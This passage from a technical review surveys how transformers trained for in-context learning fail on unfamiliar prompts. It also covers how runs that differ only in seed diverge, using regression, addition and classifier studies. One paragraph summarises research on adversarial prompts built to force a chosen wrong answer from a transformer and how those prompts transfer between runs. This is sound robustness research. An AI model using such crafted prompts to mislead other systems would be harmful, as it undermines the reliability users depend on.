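Hill and colleagues found almost the same failure when they restricted the coefficients in training instead of the inputs. This result is weaker evidence against the optimistic view, because a Bayes-optimal predictor for those training tasks would give no probability to coefficients outside the 10 trained directions and so would fail as well. The failure with restricted inputs can't be explained this way, because the training coefficients covered the whole space.

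### A signature of familiar prompts

In the same study, Hill and colleagues looked inside the model for signs of the difference. At each position, a transformer keeps a running vector that every layer adds to. They collected these vectors just before the final readout and used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the vectors' size. On familiar prompts, two directions dominated, and they were nearly the same across prompts. On unfamiliar prompts, the vectors spread over more directions, and those directions varied. Hill and colleagues call the stable pattern a spectral signature.

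To turn the signature into a detector, they measured how closely each prompt's top two directions matched a reference pair and calculated the region that should contain 95% of familiar prompts. About 94% of new familiar prompts fell inside this region, compared with 19% of prompts from the untrained directions. For a transformer trained on the whole space, the figures for the same two groups were 91% and 93%, so the signature reflects what the model trained on rather than a peculiarity of the inputs.

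A detector that misses one unfamiliar prompt in five is useful but not sufficient alone. The signature also correlated with error across prompts ($r = -0.56$), but this calculation pools familiar and unfamiliar prompts. The correlation may therefore mostly reflect the difference between the two groups, not an ability to predict which individual prompts will produce errors.

### Outputs the model cannot reach

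A different failure appears when the right answer is a large number. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, trained more than 30 small transformers on functions of one variable, $f(x) = ax + b$. In one set of models, $a$, $b$ and $x$ all came from the range −5 to 5, so the largest possible output in training was 5 × 5 + 5 = 30. They gave the largest of these models examples of $f(x) = 9x$. Its predictions followed the line up to about 30 and then went flat. At $x = 4$, which is within the training range, the model predicted about 30 instead of 36. Further out, its predictions became erratic but stayed between −30 and 30. Naim and colleagues call these limits boundary values.

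Larger models did better but still had the problem. With training values from a standard normal distribution, the limits were about ±12 for a 6-layer model and ±13.7 for a 12-layer one. When the test functions had slopes and intercepts ten times as large as in training, the 12-layer model's squared error was 73.5, compared with 199 for always predicting zero and 4.0 for averaging the outputs of the three nearest examples in the prompt. On functions of the same size as in training, the transformer had almost no error, and the averaging rule had an error of 0.03.

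Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, explain why there has to be a limit. Most transformers normalise the final vector $z$ before reading off the answer: they subtract the mean of its entries, divide by their standard deviation, multiply by fixed gains $\gamma$ and add a fixed offset $\beta$. After the division, the squares of the $d$ entries sum to at most $d$, so

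$$\lVert \mathrm{LN}(z) \rVert \le \lVert \gamma \rVert_\infty \sqrt{d} + \lVert \beta \rVert$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the prompt. Since the answer depends only on this bounded vector, it has a fixed maximum size. Every run with this architecture has such a limit, whatever its seed. Least-squares predictions can be arbitrarily large, so no run can match them on all inputs.

To test whether the model computes the right answer internally and the final normalisation merely clips it, the researchers trained a second model without that normalisation. They trained both models on straight lines with coefficients between −1 and 1, then tested them on a wider range of coefficients without changing the inputs. The table gives the mean squared errors of both models and of kernel ridge regression, a version of ridge regression that can fit curves. The last row follows from the ranges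 of the coefficients and inputs.

| Method | ±1 (as in training) | ±2 | ±3 | ±5 | ±10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| Transformer without final normalisation | 0.000004 | 0.025 | 0.63 | 5.11 | 35.98 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.00002 | 0.00009 | 0.0002 | 0.0007 | 0.002 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.44 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 11.1 | 44.4 |

Removing the limit did not help. Doubling the range raised the transformer's error more than four-thousandfold, and the same collapse occurred for polynomials of every degree from 1 to 6.

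Gradient descent with a fixed step size cannot explain how transformers respond to larger outputs, which is a problem for one of the optimist's better arguments. A learner that runs it would fail on enlarged inputs, as von Oswald and colleagues' trained layer did. But its prediction is a sum of the example outputs, each multiplied by a weight that depends only on the inputs, so if all the outputs triple, the prediction triples too and the squared error grows only ninefold. When Naim and colleagues multiplied every output in the prompt by the same factor, the transformers' predictions grew by much less than that factor. Liu and colleagues found that targets ten times as large multiplied a 12-layer model's squared error by $10^8$, whereas a method whose predictions scaled with the targets would have multiplied it by 100.

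Naim and colleagues also blame attention for the failure. As queries moved outside the training range, the first layer concentrated its attention until it was effectively using fewer than two positions in the prompt on average. Their evidence that this concentration causes the failure is weaker. Accuracy did not recover when they flattened the attention, either after training or throughout, or when they tried several alternative forms of attention, so the concentration may be a symptom of the failure as much as a cause.

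In-context learners can behave consistently even on unfamiliar prompts. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on one class of function and tested them on another, keeping the inputs the same. Given enough examples of a quadratic function, a transformer trained on linear functions did about as well as a linear model fitted to those examples by gradient descent. This supports the optimist's belief that the model has learned some algorithm, but the algorithm was wrong for the task, and the examples in the prompt could not take the model beyond the kind of function it was trained on.

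### Ambiguous prompts

Early in a prompt, many tasks may fit the few examples so far. The Bayes-optimal predictor weighs them all, which is a lot of work. Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, tested whether transformers manage it. They built MetaHMM, a collection of about 12,000 hidden Markov models, which are simple machines that move between unseen states and emit a symbol from each. One machine generates each sequence, and the transformer has to predict the next symbol without knowing which machine it is. The machines share parts, so an exact Bayesian prediction is feasible:

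$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_{\theta} p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for a machine and $x_{<t}$ for the symbols so far, and the last factor is the machine's probability given those symbols.

Transformers of all four sizes matched the exact predictor for the first few symbols, departed from it while the sequence was still short, and then moved back towards it as evidence accumulated. The departure was smaller in larger models, but none eliminated it, and extra training on short sequences didn't help significantly. Gagnon and colleagues suggest that the models memorise the statistics of very short sequences, which stops working once there are too many possible sequences to memorise. A transformer also uses about the same amount of computation on every symbol, however many machines could still have produced the sequence.

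Their remedy is a Monte Carlo predictor, which replaces the full sum with an average over a few sampled guesses. To build it, they use the trained transformer to summarise sequences long enough to identify the machine. They then fine-tune the transformer to predict symbols from these summaries, and train a separate generative model to propose plausible summaries from a short sequence. At test time, the system draws several proposals, makes a prediction from each and averages the predictions.

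For a model with 1.1 million parameters, drawing more samples brought the predictions steadily closer to the exact ones, and with five samples it did about as well as a model nearly six times its size. The remedy made the largest model's predictions worse at every number of samples. The comparison also leaves out the resources needed for the proposal model, which was deliberately large. The results therefore show that small models lack the capacity for this averaging, but not that larger ones would benefit from outside help.

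### Long prompts

The ambiguity disappears with many examples, but Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, found that another inefficiency then appears. They compared the number of examples needed to reach a given error, rather than the errors themselves. Their functions were sums of sine and cosine waves with added noise, and the learner had to infer how many frequencies each function contained. The optimal method averages ridge regressions over every possible number of frequencies.

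For modest targets, which took 19 examples on average, the transformer needed at most 10% more examples than the optimal method. For the most demanding targets, it needed about 45% more. When examples were few, the transformer was more efficient than simpler methods that pick a single number of frequencies. But for demanding targets, it failed to reach them in about a fifth of cases, even with three times as many examples as the best of those methods.

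The learner's avoidable error is the sum of the optimal method's error, which shrinks as examples accumulate, and the learner's own excess, which levelled off after a few examples. Suppose the optimal error after $t$ examples is $1/t$ and the excess is always 0.01. To reach a total of 0.05, the optimal method needs 20 examples and the learner needs 25. To reach 0.02, they need 50 and 100 respectively. The optimal method reaches 0.01 after 100 examples, but the learner can't reach it with any number of examples.

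Joo and Klabjan prove a general version and conclude that the inefficiency is intrinsic to in-context learning. But the proof assumes that the excess never falls below some fixed amount, so it shows what follows if a learner has such a floor, not that every learner has one. In their experiments, larger models and longer training prompts lowered the excess without changing the shape of the curve. If the floor is low enough for the task, a user may never notice it.

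### When approximations generalise

How well an in-context learner handles new tasks can depend on how many distinct tasks it was trained on. Raventós and colleagues varied this number, using regression with 8 coefficients and noisy outputs. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the finite-list predictor, which assumes that every prompt comes from one of the training tasks. It did very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression, which suits any task from the normal distribution that the training tasks were drawn from.

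To locate the change, they kept the number of tasks fixed and gave the model more data on each. More data pushed the model towards the finite-list predictor when there were up to $2^{14}$ (16,384) tasks, and towards ridge regression when there were $2^{15}$ or more. The threshold rose with the number of coefficients and with model size, and fell when training penalised large weights more heavily.

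The finite-list predictor is the best one for the training data, so a model that recovered it perfectly would fail on new tasks. The transformers that generalised did so by falling short of their training objective, and in this way approximating one predictor imperfectly can bring a learner closer to another.

That study drew its new tasks from the same normal distribution as the training tasks, but Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, held back a whole region of tasks from training. Their tasks were coefficient vectors of length one, which form the surface of a sphere in 10 dimensions. They trained models on a cap extending a chosen angle from one pole and tested them all the way to the opposite pole. When the cap extended less than about 120° from the pole, models did well inside it and poorly outside, but beyond 120°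 they did about equally well everywhere. Noise moved the threshold to about 135°, while the depth of the model and the number of dimensions made little difference. A second set of runs, with new starting weights and new tasks, gave consistent results.

This is generalisation, since the Bayes-optimal predictor for the cap assigns no probability to anything outside it. But a cap of 120° in 10 dimensions covers about 94% of the sphere, so the models extended their method to the remaining 6%. In three dimensions, a 120° cap covers 75%.

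Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks, from 4 to 2,048. Depending on the number and the angle, models learned only the training tasks, also learned new tasks inside the cap, or learned tasks everywhere. A model needed both many tasks and a wide spread to generalise everywhere. Goddard and colleagues suggest that the transformers of Hill and colleagues failed because perpendicular tasks have zero similarity to the training tasks, as measured by the inner product. Even a small cap includes vectors with some component in every direction, whereas Hill and colleagues left out ten directions completely.

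### The defenders' reply

A defender of the optimistic view can answer that every finite learner approximates. Even least squares on a computer rounds its results, and the error only needs to be small where people use the method. If a model fails outside its training range, the remedy is to widen the range. The critics' own experiments partly support this remedy. When Hill and colleagues trained on inputs at one, two and three times the usual size, errors on larger inputs fell substantially.

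However, Naim and colleagues found that models trained on a wider range could handle larger values but were less accurate on small ones. In the later polynomial experiments, they tried wider training ranges, longer training, training on easier problems first and different ways of encoding the numbers. They also rescaled each prompt to a standard size and then scaled the prediction back. These measures changed the size of the errors, but accuracy still collapsed beyond some point. A lack of capacity may explain part of the trade-off between range and accuracy, since the models were small and larger ones did better in several of these studies.

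The reply is right that a gap alone proves little, but the two kinds of approximation come with different guarantees. Anyone using least squares can check from the examples whether they determine the answer, and can estimate the rounding error. The range of prompts on which a trained learner is reliable depends on training data that the user may never have seen, and an ordinary prediction doesn't show whether a prompt lies outside that range. Training on more varied data makes prompts outside the range rarer but no easier to recognise.

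### What carries over to larger models

The results apply most directly to small transformers that people already use as in-context learners, such as TabPFN, which is trained on synthetic examples and predicts from tables of data. Naim and colleagues did not test TabPFN itself, but they saw the same decline on shifted data in their 10-dimensional nonlinear task inspired by it.

Large language models differ in most respects. Their training data are far more diverse, and they can write out intermediate steps or run a program. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine artificial tasks, such as checking whether a string contains an even number of zeros or whether a path leads out of a maze. Each model made 1.89 million predictions. The prompts contained up to 100 examples, and the test items came either from the same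 source as the examples or from sources increasingly unlike it.

Average accuracy rose with more examples and peaked at 50 to 100. With enough examples, models did about as well when random words replaced the instructions, so they were learning from the examples and not just following instructions. Accuracy fell as the test items became less like the examples. The decline was nearly three times as steep when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning as when it only described the task, even though step-by-step prompts gave the best results on several tasks.

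Performance also varied between tasks that a simple machine could solve in much the same way. The best average was 94% for finding a pattern in a string but only 63% for checking a route through a maze. The most a model could score by learning the task was 95%, because de Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of items. The four models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so the accuracy figures are out of date. De Wynter left out reasoning models and expected them to do better but remain sensitive to such shifts. We cannot tell from this study whether today's models are still sensitive to them.

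Wang and colleagues report a starker failure in Llama-3-8B, a small language model from 2024. The model had to sort word vectors into ten classes by a random linear rule. Its accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing, although it could easily retrieve a pair that appeared in the prompt. However, the task is hard for any method, because each vector has 4,096 entries and the prompts held at most about 1,000 examples, too few to determine the rule.

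In a small test closer to everyday use, Hill and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B, another small language model, to decode words with every letter shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The prompt stated the shift and gave examples. The procedure is the same for any shift, but a shift of 13 is a common way to hide text online and a shift of 4 is rare. The model decoded 43% of words correctly with a shift of 13 and 10% with a shift of 4.

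## The view that equal scores hide different behaviour across runs

Unlike the optimistic and sceptical views, a third view holds that the outcome of training depends on the run. Of two runs with equal training scores, one may follow the target method on unfamiliar prompts while the other fails. Researchers first documented such differences in image classifiers and language models. There is less evidence for in-context learners, and some of it comes from only three seeds.

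### Early evidence from images and language

D'Amour and colleagues argued in 2020 that underspecification is common throughout applied machine learning and that the usual test cannot detect it, because the test items come from the same source as the training data. One of their examples is an epidemic forecast. Suppose that each infected person infects $\beta$ others a day while almost everyone is still susceptible, and recovers after $D$ days on average. Cases then grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and early data determine only that difference. The rate is 0.2 a day both for $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ and for $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$, so the two pairs fit the early case counts equally well. But at the epidemic's peak, about 30% of the population would be infected at once with the first pair of values, and under 5% with the second. The forecast therefore depends on the starting values used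 in the fitting procedure.

They then looked for the same problem in full-sized classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned BiT, a larger classifier, 30 times from a single pretrained model. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
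|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The runs had almost equal accuracy on ordinary photographs, and the small spread was about what chance would produce. Jordan later argued that this is true of standard training in general. On pixelated images, the spread among the ResNet-50 runs was more than 20 times as large. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was at best weakly related to accuracy on corrupted ones, so nobody could have used it to pick out the good runs beforehand.

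Pairs of ResNet-50 runs also disagreed on 51% of the images of objects in unusual settings, compared with 16% of ordinary photographs. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the error rate rose in about the same proportion, from 24% to 74%, and less accurate runs tend to disagree more. The better evidence is that some runs were consistently worse than others on the unusual images, by more than chance would explain.

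D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease. Ten runs differed more on photographs from a camera type not used in the training data than on the standard test set.

A year earlier, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) reported a starker case in language in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, changing only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the data. On familiar examples, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. The runs disagreed less than half as often as we would expect from Jordan's calibration argument and their error rate of about 16%, so they shared many of their mistakes.

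McCoy and colleagues then tested pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, and guessing would give 50%. Even the best run did only modestly better than guessing, so the spread does not mean that some runs understood the grammar and others didn't. A run that scores 0% answers "yes" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. The seed affected how far each run relied on this shortcut, even though all 100 started from the same pretrained BERT. However, the runs were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories of test sentence.

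### In-context learners with three seeds and with hundreds

The most direct evidence on in-context regression comes from an appendix to the founding experiment, by Garg and colleagues. They trained three 12-layer transformers, each with a different seed, for problems with each of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 coefficients. At each size, the three models had similar errors on familiar prompts and on most altered prompts. With 30 or more coefficients, however, the errors varied widely between seeds on prompts whose inputs vary far more in some directions than in others, and on prompts whose example inputs all share a pattern of signs that the query lacks. When the experimenters rescaled the inputs, the errors varied widely even with 10 coefficients.

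The spread in errors on rescaled inputs is a problem for the optimist's suggestion that transformers fail on them because they run gradient descent with a fixed step size. If they did, all the runs should fail in much the same way, unless they had learned different step sizes. Part of the spread may arise only because errors on these prompts are large, which leaves more room for differences.

Three seeds are too few to measure a spread reliably. If results follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half to about six times the value measured on three runs. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If one run in five went badly wrong, three runs would include no bad one about half the time ($0.8^3 = 0.51$), and it would take 14 runs to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Garg and colleagues' positive findings are therefore safer than their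 negative ones, because wide differences among three runs show that the seed matters, whereas a fourth run could still differ from three that agree.

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, used far more seeds on a simpler task. Each prompt contains 100 items with labels of +1 or −1, followed by one of those items repeated without its label. A model can find the matching item in the prompt and copy its label, which is in-context learning. Training draws on a fixed stock of items whose labels never change, so a model can also memorise the labels. Both strategies give the right answers in training, but only copying from the prompt works on new items.

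The model, a single attention layer followed by a small network, memorised the labels when the stock held far fewer than about 10,000 items and consistently learned in context when it held far more. Nguyen and Reddy then trained about 250 runs with a stock close to the threshold. Some acquired in-context learning fairly early, others still had not after about 450,000 steps, and few fell in between. In a separate experiment, they supplied fresh items at every step, which made memorising impossible, and trained about 100 runs at each of several prompt lengths. The time taken to acquire in-context learning had a long tail, so an experimenter who stops every run at the same step may record a slow run as a failure.

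This is good evidence that the seed can determine whether a model learns in context at all. It is weaker evidence about regression, where all the runs learn in context and the question is which approximation each has learned.

### Adding longer numbers

Arithmetic also has an exact method for a model to learn, since column addition works for numbers of any length. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers of 25 million parameters to add numbers of up to 40 digits and tested them on numbers of up to 100 digits. They wrote each number backwards, so that the model could start with the units and carry as it went, and marked each digit's position with a letter.

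Ten runs used the same data in the same order but started from different weights. All ten reached a training loss close to zero within 10,000 steps and made no errors when adding numbers of the lengths seen in training. On 100-digit sums, the best run was right more than 98% of the time, while others did far worse. The paper's main reported result comes from the best of these ten runs, so someone who trained a single model the same way might not match it.

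Zhou and colleagues trained 15 models, combining three sets of starting weights with five data orders, to separate the effects of the two. Accuracy varied considerably with data order even when the starting weights were the same. Some sets of starting weights did well under most orders, which the paper compares to a lucky lottery ticket, but three sets are too few to rule out coincidence.

The scoring exaggerates some of these differences because an answer counts as right only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 99% of the time, independently, would complete a 100-digit answer correctly 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$), and one at 99.9% would do so 90% of the time. Excluding two runs with almost no correct answers, over 90% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit. So some runs with very different scores may have learned nearly the same procedure, though the two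 that almost always failed evidently had not.

### Runs that split into successes and failures

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) repeated the addition experiment with 200 seeds at each model size. They trained the models on up to 35 digits and tested them on 40. The prompts included worked examples, so the models were learning partly in context. At many sizes the results were bimodal, with one group of runs generalising well and another poorly.

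To check that strict scoring had not created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues also used a measure without a pass mark. For each sequence they took the model's loss on the token it predicted worst, then averaged over the test set $X$:

$$\text{error}(f, X) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\, \max_{i}\; L\big(f(x_{0 \dots i-1}),\, x_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $L$ is the loss. A slightly better model gets a slightly lower error, so the measure cannot turn a small difference into a large one, yet the runs still formed two clusters.

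Zhao and colleagues use this to explain emergence, the sudden appearance of a skill as models grow. Suppose that successful runs score 90% and failed ones 5%, and that a larger model raises the share of successes from 40% to 60%. The average score then rises from 39% to 56%, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%. A researcher who trains one model at each size may see a sudden breakthrough, a steady climb or no progress, depending on the seed. Models still need some capacity. On a related counting task, single-layer models never generalised to longer sequences, however wide they were.

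Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, and replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights. They then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When exam questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored close to 0%. At 10%, the runs split into one group near 0% and another at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or better.

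Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a score near 0% means the model was not producing valid answers. The runs differed mainly in their ability to answer in the required format. The distribution of loss on the general training text had a single smooth peak across the 80 seeds, with no sign of the split.

The stand-in could understate or overstate how much full pretraining runs vary. All 80 runs inherited the same lower layers, which ruled out differences that arise early in pretraining, so full retraining might produce more variety. But the models also had to recover from damage with too little data to regain their original scores, so a skill that ordinary pretraining teaches reliably may have looked fragile. The experiment shows that a language model can split this way under some conditions, but not how often complete pretraining runs would. *PolyPythias* avoids the problem by using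 ten full runs per model size, and *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that skills also appear abruptly and at random in Pythia models.

Zhao and colleagues trained another set of models from scratch to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front would instead produce "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Every question in the training data fitted both this rule and the correct one. On new sentences, most of the 80 six-layer models followed the correct rule and scored 100%, while some followed the wrong one and scored 0%. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found similar splits among hundreds of small transformers that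 all scored perfectly on familiar data.

### Failures that the loss reveals

Some runs fail in ways that show in their scores. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained eight language models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, changing only the starting weights and the data order. Oskin measured them by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Five runs finished between 19.0 and 19.7. The other three finished at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5, although nothing about the training recipe was unusual.

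The three failed runs were also worse at predicting the last word of a passage, getting 15% to 21% right compared with 25% to 27% for the other five. But they scored better on a measure of how easily a person can tell what drives each unit in the network, so anyone choosing among the eight by that measure would have picked a failed run. Oskin therefore separated good runs from bad on quality alone, before calculating any measure of legibility.

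Three of the eight runs failed, which is a high rate but an imprecise estimate, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 76%. *PolyPythias* had only two unstable runs in 50. Garg and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained without the schedule that starts with easy prompts. The loss never fell in one of their runs with 30 coefficients or in any of their runs with 50.

A developer can discard such runs and train again, which costs money but carries little risk of putting a bad model into use. Even so, the developer can tell from the loss that a run failed only by comparing it with other runs. Someone who trained only the run that finished at 21.6 might have concluded that the recipe was slightly worse than hoped.

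Hidden failures are harder to deal with because choosing the run with the lowest loss does not remove them. Zhou and colleagues' ten addition models all had almost no training loss, and both rules for forming questions fitted the training questions perfectly. Only a test on unfamiliar inputs separated those runs, and somebody had to think of the right test. Oskin's five good runs could also differ in this way, since similar scores on ordinary text do not establish that they would behave alike elsewhere.

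### Whether larger models close the spread

If runs split because the model is barely large enough to learn a skill, a larger model should learn it every time. Several results support this. Runs of Qwen2.5-0.5B split when exam questions made up 10% of the training mixture, but every run of the 1.5-billion-parameter version trained on the same mixture scored around 25% or better. Size may not be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues trained the larger model for five passes over the data and the smaller one for two. Runs of the larger model also split when exam questions were scarcer.

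Garg and colleagues' larger transformers also usually did better on two of the three kinds of prompt where runs varied most, but not on the third, rescaled inputs. Zheng and colleagues' larger programming models varied less across seeds than their smaller ones, but only in the final stage of training.

In other experiments, the variation between runs persisted or grew. Increasing the addition models from 25 million to 268 million parameters did not noticeably reduce it, and one model with 5 million parameters got 80% of 100-digit sums right, more than the largest model did. Jordan's larger BERT model varied far more across runs than the smaller one. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight pretraining runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy on most benchmarks varied greatly, even when only the starting weights changed, while perplexity stayed relatively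 stable.

D'Amour and colleagues found that the classifier BiT was much more accurate than ResNet-50 on every kind of corrupted image they tested. BiT's runs varied less than ResNet-50's on pixelated images but more on images with altered contrast. However, ResNet-50 got only 9% of the altered-contrast images right, which left its runs little room to differ.

In the question-forming task, extra capacity made the runs diverge. Three-layer models all scored around 70% on new sentences because they applied neither rule consistently. Six-layer models each applied one rule consistently, but which rule varied by seed. Some runs followed the wrong rule even with the training data most favourable to the correct one. In the counting task, widening the model reduced the share of successful runs over part of the range, then increased it again.

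These results make sense if runs split for two reasons. One is that the model lacks the capacity to reliably learn a skill that the training data reward. A larger model should help, though a harder skill may then be at the limit of what it can learn. The other is that the training data fit two rules equally well. A larger model can learn either rule perfectly, so size alone does not favour the right one. Broader data might help if they include cases where the rules give different answers.

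In-context regression allows a more direct test. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) describes prompts altered to make a particular transformer give a wrong answer chosen in advance. Prompts built against one run also worked well on other runs of the same design when the models had three or six layers, but they worked progressively less well as the models grew. The paper suggests that larger transformers may learn different algorithms from different seeds.

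That is plausible but not certain, because two models can share a method and still have different weak points. D'Amour and colleagues had shown something similar mathematically for a simple network whose first layer is random and never trained. Networks with different random first layers had the same error on familiar data, but a small shift in the inputs designed to hurt one network tripled that network's error and barely affected the others.

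Nearly all of these models are far smaller than today's strongest systems. Zhao and colleagues used toy models and partly reset ones because training many seeds of a large model is too expensive. It is therefore still unknown whether complete training runs of a frontier model would agree on unfamiliar prompts.

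## Why identical training setups lead to different models

A training seed fixes only arbitrary choices, and in a linear model the effects of those choices fade during training. Suppose a model with a single weight $a$ predicts $ax$, the right answer is always $x$, and each training step moves $a$ a tenth of the way towards 1. If two runs start with weights 0.5 apart, the weights are 0.45 apart after one step and about 0.00001 apart after 100.

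With a second layer, the model predicts $abx$, and a small difference can grow instead. Up to a constant factor, gradient descent on the squared error now changes the weights at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(1-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(1-ab)$$

If both weights start at 0.001, they grow to 1. If both start at −0.001, they fall to −1, so an initial difference of 0.002 grows to 2. The two runs still compute the same function, because $(-1)\times(-1) = 1$. This growth explains why runs end with different weights, but not why they behave differently.

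### Sensitivity to tiny changes

Summers and Dinneen found the same contrast between linear and deeper models in practice. They trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 twice with the same random choices, changing only one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. The accuracy of the two copies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass over the training data, 2.3 after two and 10.4 after three. Both finished at about 90%. But across 100 runs that differed only by such a change, pairs of runs disagreed on 10.6% of the test images. The same change to linear models did not alter any test predictions.

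Larger disturbances had hardly any more effect. Runs with completely different starting weights disagreed on 10.7% of the images, runs with a different data order on 10.6%, and runs that differed only in the graphics card's rounding on 10.5%. This is probably because a disturbance's original size no longer matters once it has grown enough to separate two runs. The figures are also close to the classifier's 10% error rate, as expected from Jordan's calibration argument. The pattern was weaker on handwritten digits, an easier task, where the tiny change produced only about half as much disagreement as all the sources of randomness combined.

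Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured how this sensitivity changes as training proceeds. They trained a network for a while, copied it, altered the copy slightly, and then trained both on identical batches. To compare the two results, they blended the weights in every proportion and recorded how far the loss rose:

$$\max_{0<\alpha<1}\; \ell\big(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta'\big) - \alpha\,\ell(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta')$$

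Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the two sets of weights and $\ell$ is the training loss. A clearly positive value, called a barrier, means the two runs settled in separate low-loss regions. In a small image classifier, changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to create a barrier. The same changes made 0.5% of the way through training produced much smaller barriers. By the halfway point, only changes about a tenth as large as the starting weights produced any barrier.

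Two networks can behave identically and still have a barrier between them if they contain the same hidden units in a different order, because blending them then mixes unrelated units. Kwok and colleagues tested for this by reordering the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible. The barriers did not shrink, and the networks' internal representations also differed. A better matching method might still find an equivalence, but the simplest reading is that the runs had learned different functions.

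In Summers and Dinneen's results, the sensitive period seems to come later. When they kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes over the data and then introduced randomness, final accuracy varied nearly as much as usual. But they kept the randomness on for the rest of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues made a single change. Runs without a barrier between them can also disagree on individual inputs. So the first steps of training may largely determine which region a run ends up in, while later noise still affects its answers.

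In Kwok and colleagues' tests, runs that started from a pretrained model were orders of magnitude more stable than runs that started from scratch, but more pretraining did not always help. On two language tasks, BERT models pretrained for 2 million steps had larger barriers after fine-tuning than models pretrained for 20,000 or 200,000 steps. OLMo, a larger language model, could also become less stable with longer pretraining when fine-tuned on mathematics problems. For networks trained from scratch, a wider and shallower design and a slower initial rise in the learning rate each reduced the sensitivity, but even together they did not eliminate it.

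### How an induction head works

Different weights have visible consequences when one run has a skill that another lacks. The standard example is the induction head, which continues patterns from earlier in the prompt. It needs two attention heads, which are units within attention layers that each compute their own attention pattern.

Suppose the sequence so far is 3 7 5 3 7 2 3 9 3. Earlier in the sequence, 7 came after 3 twice and 9 came after it once, so a reasonable prediction is 7 with probability 2/3 and 9 with probability 1/3. An induction head computes this in two steps:

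1. In the first layer, a head at each position attends to the position just before it and copies that token across. The positions that hold 7, 7 and 9 now also store a 3.
2. In the second layer, a head at the final 3 attends to the positions that store a 3. It reads out the tokens there, 7, 7 and 9, and averages them.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, reduce the mechanism to two numbers. If $A_{ji}$ is the attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$, and $s_i$ is the token at position $i$, then

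$$\log A^{(1)}_{ji} = \delta\,[\,j = i-1\,] + \text{const}, \qquad \log A^{(2)}_{ji} = \beta \sum_{k \le j} A^{(1)}_{kj}\,[\,s_k = s_i\,] + \text{const}$$

where a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The number $\delta$ sets how strongly the first head favours the previous position, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the second head favours matches. Each is nearly useless without the other. If $\delta$ is zero, the first head stores a blur of all the earlier tokens, and if $\beta$ is zero, the second head ignores what the first has stored.

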